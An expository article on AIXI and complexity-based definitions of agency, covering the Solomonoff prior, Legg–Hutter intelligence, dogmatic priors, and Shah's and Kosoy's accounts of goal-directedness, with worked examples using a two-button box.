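# AIXI as the maximum of agency in complexity-based definitions of goal-directedness

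## AIXI and the difficulty of defining an agent

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, meaning a system that learns from rewards how to act. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory specifies the best action when the probability of each outcome is known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies probabilities when they are unknown. No computer can run AIXI, but it gives theorists a fixed standard against which to compare agents that can exist.

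AIXI also scores highest on some proposed measures of agency. People readily call a person an agent, hesitate over a chess program, and hardly ever call a rock one. Several researchers have tried to replace these judgements with formulas based on the length of computer programs. AIXI maximises Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages a system's rewards over all computable environments. It might also score infinitely on a measure proposed by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which compares the complexity of a system's behaviour with the complexity of its goal. The value of such scores depends on how well the formulas distinguish agents from everything else.

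### A box with two buttons

The basic terms are easiest to define using a small game. A box has two buttons, A and B. In each of two rounds, the player presses one button, and the box then gives a reward of 1 or 0.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history of past actions and observations. For the box, "always press A" is a policy, and so is "press A, then switch to B if A did not pay". A full policy for the box has five entries, one for the first press and one for each of the four situations the player can face before the second (A paid, A did not pay, B paid, B did not pay). A deterministic policy names one of the two buttons in each entry, so there are 2⁵ = 32 of them.

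Like an agent, an environment is a rule that takes the history so far, but it gives the next observation, and any reward, instead of an action. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) defines both as functions. The agent's function maps a history to probabilities over actions, and the environment's maps a history and the latest action to probabilities over the next observation and reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes them as two machines that read each other's output but not each other's internal workings. The only asymmetry is that the environment sends rewards to the agent and receives none.

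A utility function scores whole histories. For the box, the obvious choice is the sum of the two payments. Another choice is a discounted sum, in which later payments count for less. A reward function is narrower and assigns a number to each state, transition or step.

The last component is a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment before any observation. Suppose the player considers two environments. Environment 1 gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and has weight 1/2. Environment 2 reverses these rewards and has weight 1/4. The example uses weights that sum to 3/4 because the weights in AIXI also sum to less than 1.

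### Program length and the Solomonoff prior

The weights 1/2 and 1/4 are so far arbitrary. AIXI needs a rule that sets a weight for every environment a computer could simulate, and its rule gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can simulate.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because a program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole sequence. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

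K depends on the reference machine, but only up to an additive constant. If U and V are both universal, V can run any program written for U by using an interpreter of some fixed length c. So K on V is at most K on U plus c for every string, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. This is why Hutter can call K nearly independent of the machine. But the constant, though the same for all strings, need not be small, and a difference of c bits in length changes the weight by a factor of 2ᶜ. On a machine where environment 2 has the shorter program, the two weights of the box are swapped.

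K is also uncomputable, which means that no program can take any string x and always halt with the correct value of K(x). If one existed, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first with complexity above a billion bits. That program would itself be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string it printed would have complexity below a billion bits, which is a contradiction. A computer can run all programs side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has.

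Solomonoff used program length to define probability. If the reference machine runs a program made of fair coin flips, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The probability that the output begins with x is therefore the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all programs whose output begins with x. The shortest of these programs alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), so simple strings have a high prior probability. Hutter extends this to environments by letting the programs also read the player's actions. Each program is then an environment with weight 2^(−ℓ). The result is the Solomonoff prior over all computable environments, which gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Environment 1 has a one-bit program and environment 2 a two-bit program, lengths that are unrealistically short but keep the arithmetic simple.

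The missing weight belongs to programs that run forever without producing another observation, which no algorithm can completely filter out. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two interpretations of this weight. Under the older one, it is the probability that the interaction stops, which some authors call the agent's death. Under the other, it represents ignorance, and a cautious agent assumes the worst possible continuation of the history. They prove that both interpretations give a policy the same value as long as rewards are never negative and can be zero. The box meets that condition, so its missing quarter adds nothing to any score.

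The main argument for this prior is that it predicts well. If a sequence comes from some computable probability distribution μ, the squared errors of Solomonoff's predictor add up to a finite total, at most proportional to K(μ). The errors therefore approach zero, and they do so soon if the source is simple. Acting is harder than predicting, and Hutter concedes that no acting agent can have a comparably strong guarantee.

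### The equation and a worked example

AIXI is the policy that maximises expected future reward under the Solomonoff prior. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here k is the current step, m is the last step, a is an action, o is an observation, r is a reward, and U is the reference machine. The formula is best read from right to left.

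The sum at the far right runs over every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, produces exactly the observations and rewards listed. Each program is weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)). Because the list covers the past as well as an imagined future, the sum excludes any program that would have produced a different past. AIXI learns only by excluding programs in this way.

The square bracket to its left contains the total reward from now until the end. The sums further left average over the observations and rewards the environment might send back, and the maxima between them pick the best action at each later step. Sums and maxima have to alternate in order of time because the agent chooses each later action after seeing the earlier observations. Chess programs similarly alternate between their own best move and the opponent's reply. The "arg max" at the far left gives the action that attains the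 maximum, which is the action AIXI takes.

For the box, m is 2 and the calculation runs backwards from the second press. If the first press is A and it gives a reward, only environment 1 remains, with weight 1/2, and the best second press is A again, for a total of 2. If A gives no reward, only environment 2 remains, with weight 1/4, and switching to B gives a total of 1. The best weighted total after pressing A first is therefore 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25. The same steps for B give 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.0, so AIXI presses A first.

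| Policy | Total in environment 1 | Total in environment 2 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try A, switch to B if unpaid | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Try B, switch to A if unpaid | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Always B | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Dividing the weights by 3/4, so that they add up to 1, would raise every score by the same factor without changing their order. The first policy scores 0.25 more than "always A" because it takes the first result into account. The equation has no separate bonus for curiosity or exploration, so trying things out is worthwhile only to the extent that the result can improve a later choice. If the two environments swapped weights, as they might on another reference machine, AIXI would press B first.

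A policy is Bayes-optimal under a given prior if it has the highest expected utility under that prior. AIXI is Bayes-optimal under Solomonoff's prior, but it can still do worse than another policy in a particular environment. If the box is of the second kind, AIXI collects 1, while the policy "always B" collects 2.

AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at the next action and the guess eventually stops changing, though there is no general way to tell when it has. Wyeth and Hutter cite a more careful version of the result, which applies to policies whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's.

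The score does not have to be a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace the bracketed sum with any continuous utility function over histories, roughly one whose value can be approximated to any desired accuracy from a long enough opening stretch of the history. Without some such condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, the environment gives a single reward the first time the agent takes a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

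### Every policy is optimal for something

AIXI's definition specifies its goal, but an observer of an animal, a thermostat or a trained neural network must infer any goal from the system itself. A natural first attempt is to define an agent as a system whose policy maximises expected utility for some utility function. Decision theory seems to support this definition. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few plausible axioms chooses as though maximising the expected value of some utility function.

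The attempt fails because every policy passes the test, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, one can define a utility function that assigns 1 to an action if the policy would have taken it given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then receives 1 at every step, the maximum possible.

Even a random lookup table maximises some utility function. For example, tossing a coin for each of the five entries in a policy for the box might produce this table: press B first; after a paid A press B, after an unpaid A press A; after a paid B press A, after an unpaid B press B. A player who follows it starts with the less promising button, gives it up if it pays and stays with it if it does not. The player's weighted score is 0.25, the lowest among the 32 policies. Shah's utility function awards a point for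 each press that agrees with the table, so the same player gets the maximum score of 2 in both environments and under any prior.

Shah was criticising the argument that a very intelligent AI system will look coherent to people, will therefore maximise expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals, with all the dangers that brings. The weak step is the one from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals. Shah also explains why the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not help. Most of its axioms concern gambles, and an observer who sees only which history a policy brings about sees no gambles. The remaining requirement is that preferences do not run in circles, and ranking the chosen history first satisfies it.

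The result does not depend on the details of the formula. Shah's version has a gap if the game can end early, because a policy might then gain by departing from the table once to keep the game going and collect more points afterwards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Shah points to for an earlier form of the argument, has a construction without this gap. It gives reward every few steps, but only while the entire history belongs to a chosen set H, so a single departure forfeits all later reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves the same result without utility functions over whole histories, for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward of −1 for any action the policy never takes, and 0 for the rest, makes the policy optimal, and uniquely optimal if it is deterministic.

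Reward functions still can't express every ranking of policies. In one small environment with four policies, the same paper finds that only six of twelve strict rankings can come from a reward function. A reward function can always be chosen to put a given policy first, but not always to put the others in any desired order. This limit does little to help define agency, because an observer normally sees only the one policy a system has, not how the system would rank the others.

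Forbidding utility functions that mention the system's own actions would rule out Shah's formula only in its current form. If the box had a display showing which button the player pressed last, the formula could be rewritten as a preference about what the display shows. The ban would also exclude ordinary goals, such as keeping a promise.

### Goals that are short to state

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but disputes its importance. It argues that the relevant question is whether maximising a utility function is a *good* description of the system compared with the alternatives, not whether such a description exists.

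The philosopher Daniel Dennett had worked out a similar position decades earlier. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance is to assume that the parts have functions and perform them, as when an engineer treats a circuit as a set of logic gates. The intentional stance is to ascribe beliefs and desires to the thing and predict that it will do what would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Moving up a level makes sense when it makes prediction more accurate or easier, and Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires exactly when the intentional stance works for it. By this standard, people, chess programs and thermostats all have beliefs and desires.

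The box shows the difference the stance makes. If the game is lengthened to ten presses, the number of histories for which a policy needs an entry grows from 5 to 349,525. Someone who knows that a player wants payments and expects A to be the button more likely to pay can predict nearly all of those entries from one sentence: the player will try A and then stay with whichever button pays. If coin tosses filled in the table instead, an observer could still ascribe to the player a desire to press as the table specifies. But stating that desire requires copying out the table, so it predicts nothing that the table did not already contain.

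Dennett leaves open what makes one description better than another. Complexity-based definitions of agency compare descriptions by their length in bits. They handle the problem of the random table by admitting only goals that are short to state, or by penalizing longer goals. Shah's utility function for a coin-tossed table of ten presses almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 350,000 bits, because the table can be recovered from the function. The utility function "add up the payments" takes a short program whose length hardly changes however long the game lasts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* applies the same consideration in a practical setting. It treats the existence of a suitable reward function as the easy part, then considers whether a learned model has the capacity to represent that function and whether it could learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

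Requiring only that the goal be short admits too many policies, however. "A point for every press of A" is a very short goal, and "always A" is optimal for it, so a jammed button would qualify as an agent. A utility function that gives every history the same score is even shorter, and it makes every policy optimal, including the table filled in by coin tosses. A workable definition needs a second condition, and the proposals differ on what it should be. Kosoy's, for example, also requires that any policy that does as well be much more complex than the goal.

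The proposals also differ in whether they define agency by a system's behaviour or by its internal structure. Two programs can compute the same policy in different ways. One might carry out Hutter's calculation for the box, trying both buttons in both environments and comparing totals, while the other might store the five answers and look them up. A behavioural definition depends only on the policy, so it has to give both programs the same score. A structural definition requires the system to contain a represented goal and to search through possible plans, so it would count only the first program as an agent. Dennett's definition is behavioural, which is why it counts the thermostat as an agent.

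The measures on which AIXI scores highest are also mainly behavioural. Although they refer to programs, the Kolmogorov complexity of a policy is the length of the *shortest* program for it, whichever program the system runs. AIXI can hardly be assessed any other way. Hutter's equation determines which action follows each history but doesn't specify a mechanism, and no program computes that policy exactly, so there is no working AIXI whose internals could be examined.

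## The view that AIXI is maximal because it earns the most on average

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed their measure as a definition of machine intelligence. It scores a policy by how well the policy achieves goals, so anyone who thinks that achieving goals makes something an agent can read a higher score as more agency. The measure also avoids the problem that every policy is optimal for some utility function, because all policies are scored on the same list of goals and the observer cannot pick one to fit the policy. A policy's score is a weighted average of its results across those goals.

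### Intelligence as average reward

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula puts this sentence into mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is a policy and Υ(π) is its Legg–Hutter intelligence. The sum runs over E, the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the expected total reward of π in environment μ and represents the "ability to achieve" in the sentence. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, as in AIXI's prior.

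The formula has no separate term for a goal, because each environment has its own rule for giving rewards. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. In a narrow sense the animal always wants treats, but the trainer can give treats for any trick. The box's two environments have the same buttons and differ only in which button gives the reward, so a player who does well in both has achieved two different goals. A sum over all computable environments is therefore also a sum over all goals that a computable reward can express.

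This handles both of the policies that caused trouble for simpler definitions. "Always A" does perfectly in environments that reward A but fails in those that reward B. The table of ten presses chosen by coin toss does perfectly in an environment that rewards matching the table, but that environment is so complex that it adds almost nothing to the policy's score.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity partly because an infinite list has no uniform weighting, and partly because they regard Occam's razor as a component of intelligence. On an intelligence test, for example, the correct answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong.

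An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, an elaborate world that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy. The limit of 1 on total reward removes the need to choose a discount rate. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an agent hardly plans beyond 20 steps, and some tasks will always require planning further ahead.

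An agent with a high score can also fail in a particular case. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" about each, and gives the player the note if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the more intelligent answer, since it was the best choice given what the player knew.

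Legg and Hutter also check that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. A policy that acts at random comes near the bottom. A policy that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after which observation scores higher, and versions that remember more steps or look further ahead score higher still. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below even the simple table, because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter are less sure about people. They suggest that people might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. This would be awkward for a measure of agency, since people are the clearest example of agents.

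### Why no policy scores higher than AIXI

AIXI's first place follows almost immediately from the definitions. Let w(μ) be the weight of environment μ, and let ξ be the mixture of all the environments with those weights. The expected reward in the mixture equals the weighted sum of the expected rewards in the separate environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

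AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises the right-hand side, so it also maximises the left. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves the equality in one line. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the proof is so easy because they derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equation.

In the box, AIXI's weighted score of 1.25 is the highest possible for a player who starts out ignorant. A player who knew in advance which button paid could reach 1.5. (Υ's limit on total reward would halve both numbers.)

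The proof works only if AIXI and Υ use the same weights. AIXI's equation weights an environment by summing over all the programs that simulate it, whereas Υ uses only the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment's description. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that these two methods give equivalent but not always equal mixtures. So, strictly speaking, the policy that maximises Υ is the version of AIXI built from Υ's weights.

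The result does show that the ideal is consistent. Given finitely many actions and observations, and bounded rewards with suitable discounting, some policy earns the most on average. Its average is an upper bound for every other policy. Leike and Hutter show that computable policies can get arbitrarily close to this bound. They construct a policy that follows a stored table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps and does anything afterwards. If k is large enough, discounting makes the later rewards negligible, so a table with no capacity to plan can score almost as high as AIXI.

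The result doesn't show that Υ is the right quantity. An agent can be defined as the maximiser of any formula that scores policies and has a maximum, so defining one this way doesn't support the formula. Legg and Hutter instead argue for Υ by starting from an informal definition and formalising it in steps. These steps are fairly persuasive for intelligence, if intelligence means competence at whatever task comes with a reward.

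These arguments are less persuasive for agency. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that uses AIXI's prior and plans just as carefully, but chooses its actions to *minimise* expected reward, so it has the lowest possible Υ. Yet its goal is as simple as AIXI's, it pursues that goal with equal foresight, and an observer who knew the goal could predict its behaviour equally well. Υ puts the two policies at opposite ends of the scale because it only measures success at collecting the reward that the environment offers, so a system that competently pursues another goal can score badly.

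### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

Leike and Hutter's main objection concerns the weights. They construct reference machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly.

In a longer game with the box, the player's result is the average reward per press, so every value lies between 0 and 1. The usual mixture now gains one environment, called the trap. As long as the player presses only A, the trap gives rewards as the usual mixture predicts. After the first press of B, it gives no more rewards. The trap has a prior weight of 1/2, and each of the usual weights shrinks to 1/20 of its value. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.91 for the trap and 0.09 for everything else combined.

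Suppose that A has paid on three presses out of ten so far and that the usual mixture expects this to continue. Suppose also that B would in fact pay every time. AIXI then compares these values:

| Next press | Value in the trap (weight 0.91) | Value in the usual mixture (weight 0.09) | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Try B | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.09 |

AIXI presses A. The result cannot change the two weights, because the trap and the usual mixture make the same predictions for a player who has pressed only A. AIXI therefore still prefers A after a million presses, and it keeps collecting 0.3 when it could have 1. It will press B only if the expected reward from A falls to about 0.09.

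Leike and Hutter prove this in general. For any computable policy π and any small number ε (0.1 in the example), there is a prior under which AIXI does exactly what π would do for as long as π's expected reward stays above ε. They call it the dogmatic prior because the risk of "hell" for deviating keeps AIXI following π, however arbitrary π is. The prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment, and AIXI still maximises expected reward under it. In the example, any agent that assigns the trap a probability of 0.91 should expect less reward from trying B than from avoiding it.

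The same trick doesn't work against Solomonoff's predictor, because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so a false hypothesis loses weight each time it predicts badly. AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, as Hutter had already proved, but it might not learn what rewards other actions would have brought.

As a result, AIXI can fail at tasks where much simpler policies succeed. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the doctrine is a policy that gets every third bit right and the rest wrong, AIXI follows it and earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. The threat works unless the agent cares only about the next reward.

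### Scores that depend on the reference machine

Υ uses the same kind of weights as AIXI, so changing the machine can also change the ranking. Leike and Hutter prove that if the measure stays fixed, a suitable dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also prove that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

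AIXI with its original prior may also not have the highest average score if the scoring weights come from a different machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is A, and an environment never gives any reward if the first action is A but always gives full reward otherwise. If the scoring machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The environment has a short description, so only its huge weight is contrived.

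For an agent with a fixed lifetime, there is even a machine on which all policies earn the same on average. Every program on it begins with one bit for each step of the agent's life, which determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two actions at that step. All strings of these bits have equal weight, so each action is equally likely to have either effect.

Before these results, supporters of AIXI could also cite Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a result that does not depend on any weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

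Their proof works much like Shah's construction of a utility function for any policy. Suppose another policy gets more reward than π in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. A second environment can reproduce that history and then give full reward forever if the agent takes π's action, and none otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, so it does not match or beat π in every environment. This second environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. The coin-tossed table for the box is therefore Pareto optimal, as AIXI is.

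Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a *relative* theory of intelligence, which might still serve as a gold standard once someone has chosen the machine. The thesis draws the same conclusion, contrary to Hutter's earlier expectation that AIXI would prove "universally optimal". This dependence on the machine is a bigger problem for a definition of agency than for a method of prediction. If doing nothing scores almost the maximum under some machine, we can learn little about AIXI from its having the highest score until someone has justified the choice of machine.

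### Can a natural machine be found?

One reply is that the choice of universal machine hardly matters, because changing it alters K by at most a constant. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) explains that the choice is usually irrelevant in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity because most of the theory's inequalities hold only up to an additive constant anyway. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a claim as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. Kosoy likewise holds that g, the proposed measure of goal-directed intelligence, varies between machines only by a constant.

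The reply fails for Υ because Υ lies between 0 and 1. Ten extra bits change a weight by a factor of about 1,000, which can take a policy from near the top of that range to near the bottom. The same factor is harmless for a predictor whose errors add up to a finite total on any machine. Keeping only what is true on every machine would mean giving up AIXI's first place and most of the ranking below it.

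Legg and Hutter recognized part of the problem in 2007, acknowledging that a new reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggested using only simple machines, such as ones with few internal states and symbols, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. This is plausible, and Leike and Hutter's examples do not refute it, since they use machines designed to produce bad results. But Legg and Hutter offer no proof, and their proposal also needs a standard for deciding which machines are simple.

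Leike and Hutter examine two ways to set the standard. The physicist Markus Müller tried giving more weight to machines that other machines can simulate with short programs. This requires a set of weights that stays the same when the procedure is applied again, and Müller proved that none exists. Hutter had suggested accepting only machines that a trusted machine can simulate with a short program, and one can also require that they simulate the trusted machine with a short program. One can judge how well this works by the lengths of the simulating programs.

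| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| All policies tie for m steps | a constant plus the complexity of m | m |
| Dogmatic, for policy π and threshold ε | a constant plus the complexities of π and ε | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

The test excludes the machine on which all policies tie if the agent's lifetime is long, because a life of a million steps requires a million extra bits. It is much less effective against dogmatic priors. With ε at 0.1, as in the example, simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only four extra bits. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one also takes few extra bits if the doctrine is as simple as "always A". A limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would also exclude many harmless ones, and someone must still choose the trusted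 machine before applying the test.

Symmetry is a more promising requirement. Leike and Hutter mention work by Legg and Joel Veness on a symmetric prior, under which a policy that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. The box example suggests why some form of symmetry might help. Suppose the trap must share its weight equally with a twin environment that gives the full reward forever after the first B. Pressing B is then worth at least 0.45, more than the 0.3 from A, so AIXI tries it. But symmetry doesn't settle which of the many simple environments should get the most weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) narrows the search in another way, by observing that no class of machines with good properties for induction can permit arbitrary weights, though it doesn't identify the class.

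Even a natural machine would not remove every difficulty. The thesis reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that, for every prior of this kind, there are environments in which AIXI eventually judges its current strategy good enough and stops exploring. If the environment later changes so that an action AIXI no longer tries would bring more reward, AIXI never finds out, and its reward stays below the best policy's by half the maximum. AIXI's defenders can point to narrower classes of environments where this does not happen, such as Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent. A Bayesian agent that considers only such environments, and looks further and further ahead, approaches the best possible reward whatever its prior. AIXI considers all computable environments, so that guarantee does not apply to it.

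### Adding exploration

Another reply is that AIXI does explore too little but can be modified to explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to settings with several agents, acknowledges that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally and names Thompson sampling as a remedy. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the box example, about one draw in eleven is an environment other than the trap. Some of those draws lead the agent to press B, and a single payment from B rules out the trap.

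Agents of this kind can be asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between their expected future reward and the best possible shrinks to zero in every computable environment. According to the thesis, this is the only standard it examines that is neither trivial nor dependent on the prior. But an agent can meet it despite behaving badly for any finite time, and even after ruining its own prospects. If the trap is real, the first B ends all reward, so every later action yields the same reward of zero and counts as optimal.

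*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) reports a proof that every asymptotically optimal agent is eventually incapacitated, because it has to keep testing actions that might be disastrous. It also describes an alternative, Mentee, which explores only by following a human mentor and learns to outperform the mentor. Mentee did better than the asymptotically optimal agents in simulated grids with traps, but it is not asymptotically optimal and needs a mentor who already knows how to stay safe.

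None of these agents can be used to defend the claim that AIXI is maximal. AIXI has the highest Υ for its own weights, so exploring more cannot raise that score. If exploring more does make an agent better, then Υ with those weights is a poor measure of how good an agent is.

### AIXI as the ideal in recent work

Researchers still use AIXI as the ideal, some more cautiously than others. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) calls it universally optimal and cites its Pareto optimality, a property that Leike and Hutter had already shown every policy has. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that is part of the agent's definition, so the environment need only produce observations. Their version of AIXI is no longer tied to rewards from the environment, or to Υ, which counts only those rewards.

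The most prominent recent use is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg, Hutter and Orseau. *From AGI to ASI* asks how AI might develop beyond the human level, and places systems on a continuum of Legg–Hutter intelligence with AIXI at the end. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as optimal only in expectation under its prior. They say they do not use the score literally; it gives a formal basis to the idea of performing well on ever larger classes of tasks.

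They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a method of training a language model, not the finished model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same data. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set grows towards all computable tasks.

Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Data would help in the box example, where one recorded press of B that produced a reward would rule out the trap. But data would not rule out a trap in which B becomes fatal only after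 the millionth press. This environment is consistent with any shorter record, and its program needs only about twenty extra bits to specify the number. Even an agent that has seen a great deal of data is therefore in the same position as Legg and Hutter's player before the thirteenth note, and only the prior determines how seriously it takes the possibility of such a trap.

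## The view that an agent is a policy far more complex than its goal

Legg and Hutter score every policy on the same list of goals. Kosoy instead lets the observer choose the goal and prior that best explain the policy. The measure g is the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal as well as the policy does, minus the combined length of the goal and prior. A policy therefore scores high if its goal and prior can be described briefly but no short program achieves the goal as well.

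### From short goals to a difference in length

Kosoy starts from the fact that every policy is optimal for some utility function, and adds that a contrived prior can make a policy optimal just as a contrived goal can. An observer could say that the player who follows the coin-tossed table wants only payments, but believes that any departure from the table leads to disaster. This belief is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, used here to explain the player's behavior. A definition that restricts only the goal would allow this explanation.

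Kosoy's remedy is to require the policy to be much more complex than the goal and prior combined. A fixed cap on the number of bits in the goal and prior would be arbitrary, because a goal that takes 100 bits on one reference machine might take 300 on another. If the difference in complexity is large enough, the choice of machine hardly affects it. The requirement also fits Dennett's intentional stance, which is most useful when beliefs and desires are much quicker to state than the behaviour they predict.

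For any policy that a computer can work out from its goal, however, the difference cannot be large. A program can contain the utility function U, the prior ζ and a general planning routine, such as the backward calculation used for the box. Its output is the optimal policy, so

$$K(\pi)\le K(U)+K(\zeta)+c$$

where c is the length of the planning routine, which is the same for every goal. A short description of the goal is then already a short description of the behaviour.

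Kosoy at first concluded that the idea could work only if the measure also counted computing time and memory, since planning usually takes far more of both than stating a goal does. This leads to the bounded version of g. Kosoy later noticed that the inequality holds only if the planning routine finishes. The Solomonoff prior is a mixture of computable environments, but the mixture is uncomputable, so a routine that plans under it never obtains the exact values it needs to compare. Hutter's equation describes the optimal policy in one line, but K counts only programs that output the actions, and no such program exists.

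### The unbounded definition

In Kosoy's original unbounded definition, g(π) is at least G if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\;\Longrightarrow\;K(\pi')\ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0\|\zeta)+K(U)+G$$

The condition on the left picks out the policies whose expected utility under ζ is at least as high as that of π. The definition uses the complexity of the shortest such policy, not that of π itself, so that pointless complexity does not count. Suppose the box had a lamp that the player could switch on and off without affecting the payments. A player who switched it in a pattern set by coin tosses would have a very complex policy, but a player who left the lamp alone would collect just as much with a short one.

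On the right, K(U) is the price of the goal. Kosoy has in mind a program that specifies a discount factor and a rule for computing each step's reward from the history. The term D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is the price of the prior. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior. If the box's two environments were the only ones, ζ₀ would give them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. The divergence averages log₂(ζ₀/ζ) over the environments, using ζ₀'s probabilities:

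| Probability of environment 1 under ζ | Probability of environment 2 under ζ | Price of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 bits |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.33 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.4 bits |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

A prior that rules out anything that has positive probability under ζ₀ incurs an infinite penalty, so every admissible explanation must assign some probability to every computable environment.

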